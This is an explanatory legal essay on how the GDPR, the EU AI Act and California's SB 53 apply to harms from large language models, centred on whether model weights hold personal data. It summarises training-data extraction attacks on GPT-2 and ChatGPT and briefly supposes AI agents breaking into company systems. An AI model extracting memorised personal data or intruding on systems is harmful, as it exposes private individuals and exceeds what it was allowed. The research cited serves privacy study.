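# Data protection law and AI safety regulation: which law answers for harms from large language models

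## Two bodies of law and the harms each was written for

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public, and companies now build them into customer service, office software and programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Two bodies of law apply to the developers. Data protection law governs how information about identifiable people is handled, and in the European Union (EU) it consists mainly of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Safety regulation requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale or catastrophic harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, both contain such rules.

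Legislators finished the GDPR more than six years before ChatGPT appeared. The safety rules are newer and were written to address different risks, such as hacking and biological attacks. The harms that people now suffer from chatbots do not fall clearly under one or the other, so anyone with a grievance has to work out which law covers it, if any does, and that depends partly on how the model was made.

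### How a model is made, and where personal data comes in

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if it is public or false. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, splits a model's life into two phases in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Development covers everything before release, including writing code, collecting text and training, and deployment covers all use of the model afterwards.

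Developers train large language models on vast quantities of text, much of it gathered by web scraping, the automated copying of publicly accessible pages. These pages include news reports, forum threads, social media posts and personal websites, so the training text contains personal information such as names, quarrels and illnesses. Software splits the text into short fragments called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable next time. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write fluent prose. Its weights also contain a good deal of information about people, though not in separate records that can be looked up by name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers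 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and that someone may later be able to extract it.

The EDPB distinguishes between third-party training data, which a company scrapes or buys, and first-party training data, which it collects directly from people. A company that runs a messaging service or a chatbot holds a lot of first-party data, and its users may not know that this data could be used for training.

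Initial training produces a program that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the companies that use their models often do the same. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of the course Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a customer-support tool on its earlier exchanges with customers. The customers wrote to get a problem solved, so using their messages to adapt a model is a new purpose, and the company needs their consent or another lawful ground for it.

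Once the model is in use, users enter personal data in their conversations, such as their own medical worries or a colleague's. Many providers keep some of this material to improve performance, so conversations with one model can help train the next. Models can also generate personal data. If a model generates a slander about a real person, *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* counts the text as personal data even though it is false, because accuracy is a duty that applies to personal data, not a condition for being personal data. This matters a great deal for chatbots because they regularly generate plausible falsehoods.

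A company that builds a product on someone else's model knows what its customers will do with the product but usually cannot alter the model, while the developer, which can, does not know every use. Each law therefore has to divide responsibility between them, and the two laws use different terms. Under the GDPR, the responsible party is the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data is processed. A developer is likely to be the controller for training, while a business that uses the model can be the controller for its own use. The AI Act instead distinguishes between providers, which place a model or system on the market, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority.

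### A law of individual rights

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) dates from 27 April 2016, and companies have had to comply with it since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive. It is based on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Article 1 of the regulation aims to protect the fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons while keeping personal data free to move within the EU (*General provisions*, on the website of Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD).

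A controller may process personal data only if at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 applies. One is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the processing is necessary and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. Legitimate interest matters most for scraped text, because no developer can ask everyone who has posted on a forum for consent. Article 9 gives stricter protection to special category data, which covers matters such as health, religion, politics or sexual life. If processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must first write an impact assessment analysing those risks. People can ask to see their data and have it corrected or deleted. They can also complain to a data protection authority, the independent national regulator that enforces the law, and go to court.

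Whether the GDPR applies does not depend on how capable the model is. It covers a small model that a hospital trains on patient records just as it covers the largest chatbot.

### Two laws on dangerous capabilities

The AI Act, by contrast, was modelled on product safety law, as the Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection course explains in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*. It regulates the technology, whereas the GDPR regulates what an organisation does with data. The Act is based mainly on Article 114 of the same treaty, which covers the internal market. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a comparison of the two laws for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also classes the Act as product safety regulation, though with a concern for individual rights built in.

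Most of the Act concerns systems with a particular purpose. It bans a short list of practices, including systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as those in its list of sensitive fields. For some of those uses, it also requires its own kind of impact assessment, on fundamental rights. Sorting by purpose does not work for a program that can draft a poem, debug software or answer a medical question. The legislators therefore added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, which includes large language models.

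Within that chapter, the strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the original statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of 2025. These provisions make the AI Act a safety regulation. They also cover individual rights to a limited extent, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, but only where those effects can spread at scale.

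The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 2026, amended the Act, easing some duties and banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. A companion proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the legislators in late October 2026, according to Fazlioglu.

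In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill on the largest models, and convened a group of experts, which delivered its report in June 2025. The result was SB 53, which an analysis from the California State Assembly describes as much narrower than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents it as a way to both protect public safety and encourage innovation.

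SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, the term in US state laws for harm above a stated number of casualties or amount of damage. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. The state does not write the framework, so a developer could comply by setting low standards and meeting them. The legislators seem to have known this, since their findings concede that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. They also did not try to cover every harm a chatbot can cause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*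 (2025), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the statute's subject with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

### What each law gives an injured person

| | GDPR | AI Act: rules on systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | Processing of personal data | Placing a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market | Training a model with computing power above a set threshold; the main duties fall on developers with high revenue |
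| Whom it protects | Living people whom the data identifies | The public in the EU | The public, against harm of catastrophic size |
| Who holds rights | Every person whom the data concerns | Mainly companies that build on the model, which may complain to the AI Office | Employees who report dangers or violations |
| Before or after harm | Both: legal basis and impact assessment before; correction and compensation after | Mostly before: testing and risk reduction; incident reports after | Mostly before: safety framework and release report; incident reports after |
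| Who enforces it | National data protection authorities, and courts when a person sues | The European Commission, through the AI Office | California's Attorney General |
| What remedy exists | Correction, deletion, orders, fines, compensation | Corrective measures and fines; no compensation | Civil penalties; no compensation for victims; court protection for employees who suffer retaliation |

For someone who has already been harmed, the row on rights matters most. The AI Act lets any person complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products, which must take the complaint into account. But only the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, and the specific right to complain about their providers belongs to downstream companies. In California, a member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency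 Services, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the victim has no claim to the money.

Whether the GDPR helps someone harmed by a language model depends on whether the harm comes from how someone handled information about the victim, and often it does not. *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* argues that the GDPR must be the main law that answers for harms from language models, because many of them can affect identifiable persons. That reason is not enough, since almost every human victim is identifiable.

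### Four harms

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had killed his children, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The harm is the false information itself, and it falls on an identifiable person. noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, therefore filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR's rule on accuracy (noyb, 2025).

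A company also harms identifiable people when it trains its model on their private messages. No false statement is involved, the model may never repeat any of what they wrote, and they may never find out.

When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the damage is to the user's health. The GDPR governs how the developer handles its records of the conversations, some of which are special category data, but correcting or deleting those records would not undo the encouragement. The rules on systemic and catastrophic risk were written for harms on a far larger scale than one teenager's injury, however grave.

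AI agents are models that carry out a series of actions on computers with little or no supervision. If they break into another company's systems, they harm a third party and potentially the public. This comes closest to the harms SB 53 was written to prevent. The company that was broken into has no rights under the GDPR, which protects only human beings, although its customers may have some if the agents reached their records. Most break-ins would also fall short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

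Liability law and consumer law together offer a third possibility, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 rules out. Under liability law, an injured party can sue for compensation, for instance over negligence or a defective product.

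## Deciding whether data protection law covers a model

Personal data can be in four places in a language model's development and use: the training data, the weights, the text users enter and the text the model generates. Data protection law usually covers three of these, but regulators disagree about whether it covers the weights. This matters because companies keep storing, selling and downloading weights long after training ends.

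### Training data, prompts and output

A developer that scrapes web pages, filters them and trains a model on them processes personal data at each step. Much of the text will concern nobody in particular, but under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July 2026, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless the holder treats the two parts separately. Deleting names may not make the data anonymous, since any combination of details that sets someone apart makes them identifiable. The EDPB gives the example of a street where only one person is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog. A developer can try to anonymise the text before training, but anonymising is itself processing and needs a legal basis.

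When a company trains a model on its users' private messages, the GDPR applies to the training even if the finished model cannot reproduce any part of those messages.

The law also applies to prompts, which can contain more personal data than the user typed. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains that a chatbot consists of a model and other software, which may add material from a database or a web search to the prompt before it reaches the model. AI agents that break into a company's systems and open its customer files also bring personal data into the model's input.

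The law also covers output about an identifiable person. Even the Hamburg DPA, which takes the narrowest view of the weights, accepts that if a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can ask the organisation running it for access, correction and, in some cases, deletion, at least for the input and output. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, therefore has rights under the GDPR whether or not the weights count as personal data. The dispute over the weights affects how far those rights apply to the model itself.

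### The EDPB's test for the weights

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data, even if the developer trained it on such data. The board replied in Opinion 28/2024 that it does not always do so, and that regulators must assess each model separately.

Some models cannot be anonymous because of their purpose, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. The EDPB sets two conditions for other models to count as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used, and the assessment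 must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A risk can be above zero and still be insignificant. Whether it is depends on cost, time, the available technology and access to the model. A regulator may therefore expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods.

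The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should check how it chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's data. Output filters help only with the second condition, because they make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but remove nothing from the weights. If a model withstands a known attack, that is evidence only that it resists that attack. If the regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

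### Hamburg's case that a model stores no personal data

The Hamburg DPA had published the opposite view five months earlier, in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not processing. It reasoned that a model that outputs "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") assembles the sentence from tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which carries information about a person. On this account, the weights contain only facts about language, such as that in certain contexts "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than the "he" of *Mühe* ("effort") is.

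Hamburg then compares the weights with things the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Hamburg argues that the weights point to nobody, so the information in them does not "relate" to a person in the legal sense, whatever tools anyone has for extracting it. Its paper cites similar guidance from October 2023, in which the Danish authority likened a model to a statistical report.

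In the EDPB's view, by contrast, information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. This seems right, since a letter saved on a hard disk plainly contains personal data, although none of the ones and zeros that encode it refers to its author. Hamburg anticipates a similar comparison with encryption and replies that a key restores all of an encrypted text, whereas nothing restores all of a model's training data. But the law does not require complete restoration. The EDPB's test must be met for every individual, and under its draft guidelines a re-identification technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

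Hamburg's fallback argument is harder to dismiss. Under the CJEU's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. The Hamburg DPA argues that attacks on a model require expertise and time that ordinary users lack. The attacker also needs the original training data to tell a memorised sentence from an invented one, and developers rarely publish it. Anyone who deliberately bypasses a developer's safeguards may also be breaking German criminal law.

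Other German regulators have been less ready to treat models as anonymous. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg authority said in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, and that a provider must therefore assess whether third parties can obtain personal data as output. The federal authority, the BfDI (2025), stated when it opened a consultation on AI models that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

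### What researchers have extracted

How much effort extraction takes is a question of fact, and Hamburg and the EDPB cite the same two experiments on it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate 600,000 passages. They selected 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Of those, 46 contained the names of individuals who were not in the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. GPT-2 repeated its training data far less often than 604 times in 1,800, because the team had picked the most suspicious passages. But the experiment shows that a model can retain a private individual's phone number. It also weakens two of Hamburg's points. Hamburg describes extraction as something seen in fine-tuned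 models, but GPT-2 was not fine-tuned. And an attacker does not always need the training data to recognise a real person's details, since the team first checked for matches by searching the web, before OpenAI confirmed them against the training data.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained some that the model had memorised. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so they confirmed the matches against nine terabytes of text from public datasets. Their attack made ChatGPT repeat training data 150 times as often as in ordinary use, when it had seemed to repeat very little. This supports the EDPB's caution about test results, because a developer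 that had tried only older attacks would have thought the model much safer than it was.

The Hamburg DPA objects that the $200 covers only the queries, not the researchers' expertise and time or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. That objection is fair for the first team to attempt such an attack but weaker for later teams that can use a published method, although developers tend to block the attacks they learn about. The EDPB now considers that most documented re-identification techniques need few resources and run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further.

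Models differ a great deal in how much of their training data they memorise. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google, 2025) found that Google's open models completed passages from their training data much less often than earlier models did, and that software scanning for personal information detected none in the memorised text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, though not most of the books tested. The second study concerns novels, not personal data, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that weights hold only general patterns of language. Google's result suggests that a developer can reduce memorised personal data to a very low level, but it comes from a single kind of test that Google ran on its own models.

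This evidence supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than Hamburg's general rule. Information about most people named in the training data probably can't be recovered from the weights, but information about some of them can, and nobody can tell which models retain it without testing. A developer with no test results should assume that its weights are personal data.

### Why it matters who holds the data

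The effort needed to identify someone also depends on who is trying. This has mattered more since September 2025, when the CJEU decided *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken charge of Banco Popular Español in 2017 and later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so nobody could tell who had written them without additional information held separately. Commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower EU court annulled its decision.

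The CJEU set that judgment aside and sent the case back. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the comments' content, purpose or effects to establish a link. The court also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. It may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people concerned. The SRB's duty to inform, however, arose when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the people who wrote them at that point, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could later do the same.

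The Swiss law firm VISCHER had proposed something similar for language models in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether data protection law covers a model depends on who writes the prompts and who can access the output.

In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB builds the ruling into a general method. A holder first asks for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous, and then what means those people are reasonably likely to use. Several rules limit how far a holder can benefit from its own ignorance:

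- A processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf, takes on the position of the controller it works for. If the controller can identify people, the data is personal for both.
- If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and it cannot rule out that the recipient could identify people, the data becomes personal for the holder as well.
- A legal ban on identifying people normally counts as a barrier, but not if there is evidence that those involved are likely to ignore it. A ban in a contract does not count as a ban in law.
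- Data that is anonymous today can become personal again as technology improves or other information leaks.

*Think your data is anonymous?* (Mondaq, 2026), a practitioner's commentary, describes the rule on processors as difficult to follow because the same dataset can fall outside the GDPR when an independent company receives it but be fully regulated when a contractor does. The EDPB's main reason for the rule is that controllers could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing the work.

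The draft also contains three technical criteria for anonymity. Data is safely anonymous if it contains no unique combination of attributes relating to one person, if nobody can link it to other data about the same person, and if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from it. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but deciding that requires further analysis. Models usually have no records that could be isolated or linked, so the inference criterion matters most for them. The EDPB explicitly says that a model fails this criterion if a prompt elicits new information about a particular person and the inference is meaningful.

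An inference is meaningful if it is liable to affect the person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. The EDPB's formal test for the second condition compares the results of processing the data with and without everything about one person, say John Smith. For a language model, this means training two models. If both reveal a fact about Smith equally well, the inference comes from general knowledge. If only the model trained on the full data reveals it, the inference depends on his data. A model could guess from Smith's name that he speaks English without having seen anything he wrote, but it could hardly produce his phone number that way. Retraining a large model for each person in its training data is impractical, but the EDPB also allows developers to trace how the model reached the inference or, if neither method is possible, to show that it could have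 come from general knowledge.

Another of the EDPB's examples partly supports Hamburg. Someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as identification. By the same reasoning, an attacker who obtains a mixture of real and invented phone numbers from a model and cannot tell them apart has not identified anyone. The outcome then depends on whether something as simple as a web search would separate the real numbers from the invented ones.

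The EU may also write the holder-based approach into the GDPR. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a clarifying when pseudonymised data is personal. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports this in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and reads the article as reflecting *EDPS v SRB* and the draft guidelines. An April 2026 Council note describes an earlier version, which would have moved part of the GDPR's recitals on identifiability into its binding text and asked the EDPB for an opinion on the details. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb objects that user IDs, IP addresses and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data is personal. The article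 is not yet law. It might also change little for language models, because it concerns pseudonymised data and a memorised name is not a pseudonym.

### The same weights in two companies' hands

Suppose a developer trains a model partly on forum posts, and the weights retain a post in which a woman gives her name, phone number and the name of her illness. The developer publishes the weights. A small firm downloads them and uses the model on its own servers to summarise invoices.

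For the developer, the weights are personal data if it can recover the post from them with reasonable effort. It probably can, because it has the training data to compare with the model's output. Deleting the training data afterwards would not necessarily change the result. Because the developer has published the weights, it has to consider what everyone who downloads them might do.

The firm decides why and how it uses the model, so its own position matters. It does not have the training data and has no interest in the woman. But the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motive, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. The firm could use published extraction tools or hire someone who knows how. A licence that forbids extraction would not mean that extraction is prohibited by law, and because the model runs on the firm's own servers, the firm probably would not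 be bypassing anyone's safeguards.

The firm's position also differs from that of Deloitte, which could not identify the authors without information that the SRB had kept back. The woman's post contains her name, so anyone who gets the model to output the post can identify her. If extraction is feasible at all, the weights are therefore likely to be personal data for the firm as well as for the developer.

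The ruling would matter more if a hospital had fine-tuned the model on notes that refer to patients only by code numbers, and had kept the list that matches codes to names. The weights could then be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for an independent company that downloads them, as long as nothing else in the notes identifies a patient. A cloud company that stores the weights for the hospital would be a processor, and would have to treat them as personal data even though it cannot identify anyone.

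In Hamburg's view, the developer, the firm, the hospital and its cloud company do not hold personal data merely by storing the weights.

### What follows if the weights are personal data

If the weights are personal data, storing, copying and sharing them count as processing. The small firm becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis, even if it never asks the model about anyone. It has to tell people how it uses their data, as far as the GDPR requires, and keep the weights secure. If the weights are stolen, it may have to report a personal data breach. Requests for access, correction or deletion can apply to the model itself as well as its output, although they are technically difficult to carry out.

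The firm's position is harder because the woman's post mentions her illness, which is special category data. The EDPB cites a 2023 CJEU ruling on data that a company collects in bulk and cannot separate at the time of collection. Under that ruling, if the set contains even one item of special category data and no exception applies, the ban on processing such data covers the whole set. If regulators extended that reasoning to model weights, which nobody can sort into sensitive and harmless parts, many companies that download models would find it hard to comply.

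If the weights are anonymous, data protection law doesn't apply to storing them. It still applies to what goes into the model and what comes out, as in Hamburg's account. The rule that personal data must be accurate would then apply to a chatbot's statements about Holmen but not to the model that produced them.

### A model trained unlawfully

Data protection authorities have wide discretion in how they act against a developer that trained a model without a legal basis. They can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, Opinion 28/2024 allows them to order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, and authorities may consider the seriousness of the infringement, the risk to the people concerned, the amount of personal data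 and what is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider whether the developer could remedy the infringement in another way, such as by retraining the model.

If a model was trained unlawfully, whether anyone may keep using it depends mainly on whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the original developer runs it, the data protection authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects the later use. A developer that relies on legitimate interest for that use must take the earlier breach into account in the assessment, partly because people would not expect a company to keep using data it had no right to process.

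If another company runs such a model, it has to make appropriate checks before using it. The EDPB expects it to consider where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and to check more closely when the risk to people is greater. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. Regulators may take that declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance. The Hamburg DPA is more lenient toward the company running the model. It holds that only the developer answers for unlawful training and that the breach does not make it unlawful to use the model. National law can be stricter than either position. Italy's data protection code, which the EDPB cites, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

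If the developer has made the model anonymous, the EDPB's position is close to Hamburg's. The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not make it unlawful to process the data that users later enter, though regulators can still take action over the training itself. A developer that broke the law therefore has a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous, but it would have to support the claim with the documentation and test results that Opinion 28/2024 calls for.

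## Finding a lawful basis for training on personal data

A data protection authority can order a developer to erase a model trained without a legal basis, so the developer has to establish one before it collects any text. Of the GDPR's six legal bases, legitimate interest is usually the only realistic one for a private company that scrapes the web, and the company can fail the test for it. Special category data needs a second permission under Article 9, which is much harder to obtain.

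### Why developers do not ask for consent

A company that scrapes web pages has no direct relationship with the people who wrote them or appear in them. It usually cannot identify them all, let alone ask for their consent beforehand. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft adopted for public consultation in July 2026, therefore treat consent as most probably unavailable. The remaining legal bases, such as a contract with the person or a legal obligation, rarely fit either.

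People do not consent to training just by posting in public. Some do not know that information about them is online. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to visit, but the EDPB does not accept the absence of such a file as consent.

Consent is more practical for first-party data, because a company can ask its own users. But a user can agree only to the use of her own data, and much of what people write is about other people. She can also withdraw her consent at any time, and the model may already have been trained on her posts by then.

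### Three steps, applied to public posts

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on public posts from a social network that it does not own. One user is a nurse who has written under her own name for ten years about cycling, her hospital's managers and her brother's depression. To rely on legitimate interest, the company has to pass three tests, and it bears the burden of proof in each, as European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) points out.

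A developer relying on legitimate interests must first name the interest, meaning a benefit that it or a third party expects from the processing. The interest has to be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB has accepted developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example. The interest is harder to describe for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what people will use it for. The EDPB then recommends describing the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific, and whether the model is for internal use. Few developers are likely to fail at this stage.

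The second test is necessity, which means that the processing must serve the stated purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The EDPB suggests that developers consider synthetic or pseudonymised text, and that they set narrow criteria for what they collect instead of scraping much of the internet. The GDPR allows training on very large amounts of data, but not on personal data that the developer does not need. The company could hardly claim to need the nurse's phone number, which software can recognise by its format and filter out, but it has a better case for needing her prose. Regulators will find this test difficult to enforce, since they can rarely train a second model on less data to see how much worse it would be.

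The third test weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The nurse has an interest in controlling what happens to her posts. People may also censor themselves if they think developers will collect everything they write, or a model could help someone identify an anonymous author. The EDPB gives these concerns more weight for private data, such as a person's location or finances, and for data about children. It also acknowledges that deleting personal data from a trained model is difficult with current technology.

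Much then depends on what the nurse could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers that users can expect developers to scrape their posts if the network is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and warns them that others may scrape what they post. They cannot expect this if the network blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow training on its users' data. A privacy notice on the developer's own website does not by itself create the expectation.

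If the balance is against the company, it can still shift it with safeguards, as long as these go beyond what the GDPR requires anyway. The EDPB lists several, including:

- leaving out pages that require a login, sites on especially sensitive subjects and material outside a chosen period
- publishing an up-to-date list of the scraped sites, and letting people object before collection starts
- replacing names with placeholders, and deleting unnecessary personal data as soon as possible
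- removing duplicate passages from the training data and taking other steps to stop the model from memorising and repeating it.

In one EDPB example, an organisation that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text generator generally can if it respects copyright, limits memorisation, names its sources, helps people exercise their rights and restricts problematic output. This developer also uses only material that the people concerned have manifestly made public themselves. No large collection of social media posts fits that description, because people post about one another, as the nurse did about managers who may have published nothing themselves.

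The company can probably rely on legitimate interest for the nurse's posts about cycling if it takes these precautions and the network warns its users about scraping, but probably not if it has to get around a technical block to reach the posts.

### Health, religion and politics in scraped text

The posts about the brother's depression contain special category data. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. It could apply if the nurse had disclosed an illness of her own, but not to her posts about her brother's. Alex Jameson's *Mind the gap*, a comparison of EU and UK guidance by a lawyer at Bird & Bird, concludes that no condition in Article 9 applies neatly or generally to model development.

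Filtering only partly solves the problem. A filter can exclude a forum for people with depression, but it will miss a single mention of someone's depression in a post on another subject, and the developer may not discover what it has collected until after the scraping. Under a strict reading of Article 9, that one mention could make the scraping unlawful.

To avoid this result, the EDPB turns to a CJEU judgment of 2019 on search engines, *GC and Others*. The court held that the ban on processing special category data applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". An operator therefore does not have to check every page in its index in advance. It has to examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal. The EDPB considers that the same reasoning can help a developer that meets four conditions:

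- its processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant respects
- it collects special category data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this
- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the data is included
- it takes the measures within its power to keep such data from spreading.

The EDPB attaches considerable duties to the last condition. The developer must filter before it scrapes, delete special category data as soon as it finds any, and respond to plausible requests for deletion. It must also filter the model's output, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and keep monitoring after release. If someone develops a reliable way to make a model unlearn particular data, the developer should consider using it.

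The comparison with a search engine is the weakest part of this approach, and the EDPB does not spell out which similarities count. A search engine can remove a link within days, but a developer that has trained a model on the brother's illness can usually only try to suppress the output. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if its items cannot be separated. But applying that ruling strictly would make it almost impossible to train a large language model on web text in the EU, which the EDPB evidently does not want.

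Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with acknowledging that controllers may not know what they have collected and that models cannot easily unlearn data, but argues that the EDPB's requirements do not always account for these limits. For example, a developer that discovers special category data must delete it, which is possible for a dataset but probably not for a model already trained on it.

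### The Cologne court's ruling on Meta

A German court applied the 2019 judgment to social media posts more than a year before the EDPB's draft. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on public posts and comments by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, unless they objected. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May. On the provisional examination such proceedings allow, the court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

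The court accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. In the balancing test, it gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could also find. Users had been able to learn of the plan from Meta's notices, and could object or make their posts private. Meta had also committed to removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The Irish authority, Meta's main supervisor, had not acted to stop the training. The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, that Meta was unlawfully combining data from its services.

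The court held that users who publicly post special category data about themselves have made that data public. It relied on *GC and Others* to hold that, for other people mentioned in the posts, the ban on processing such data takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove it.

Several parts of this reasoning can be challenged. Meta can contact its users directly, so the usual reason for not asking for consent, that a scraper cannot reach people, does not apply. noyb made this argument in a cease-and-desist letter shortly before the ruling, demanding that Meta obtain consent. Someone who posted in 2012 could hardly have expected her words to train a chatbot, and a notice sent in 2025 does not change what she expected at the time. People without an account may never have seen the notice.

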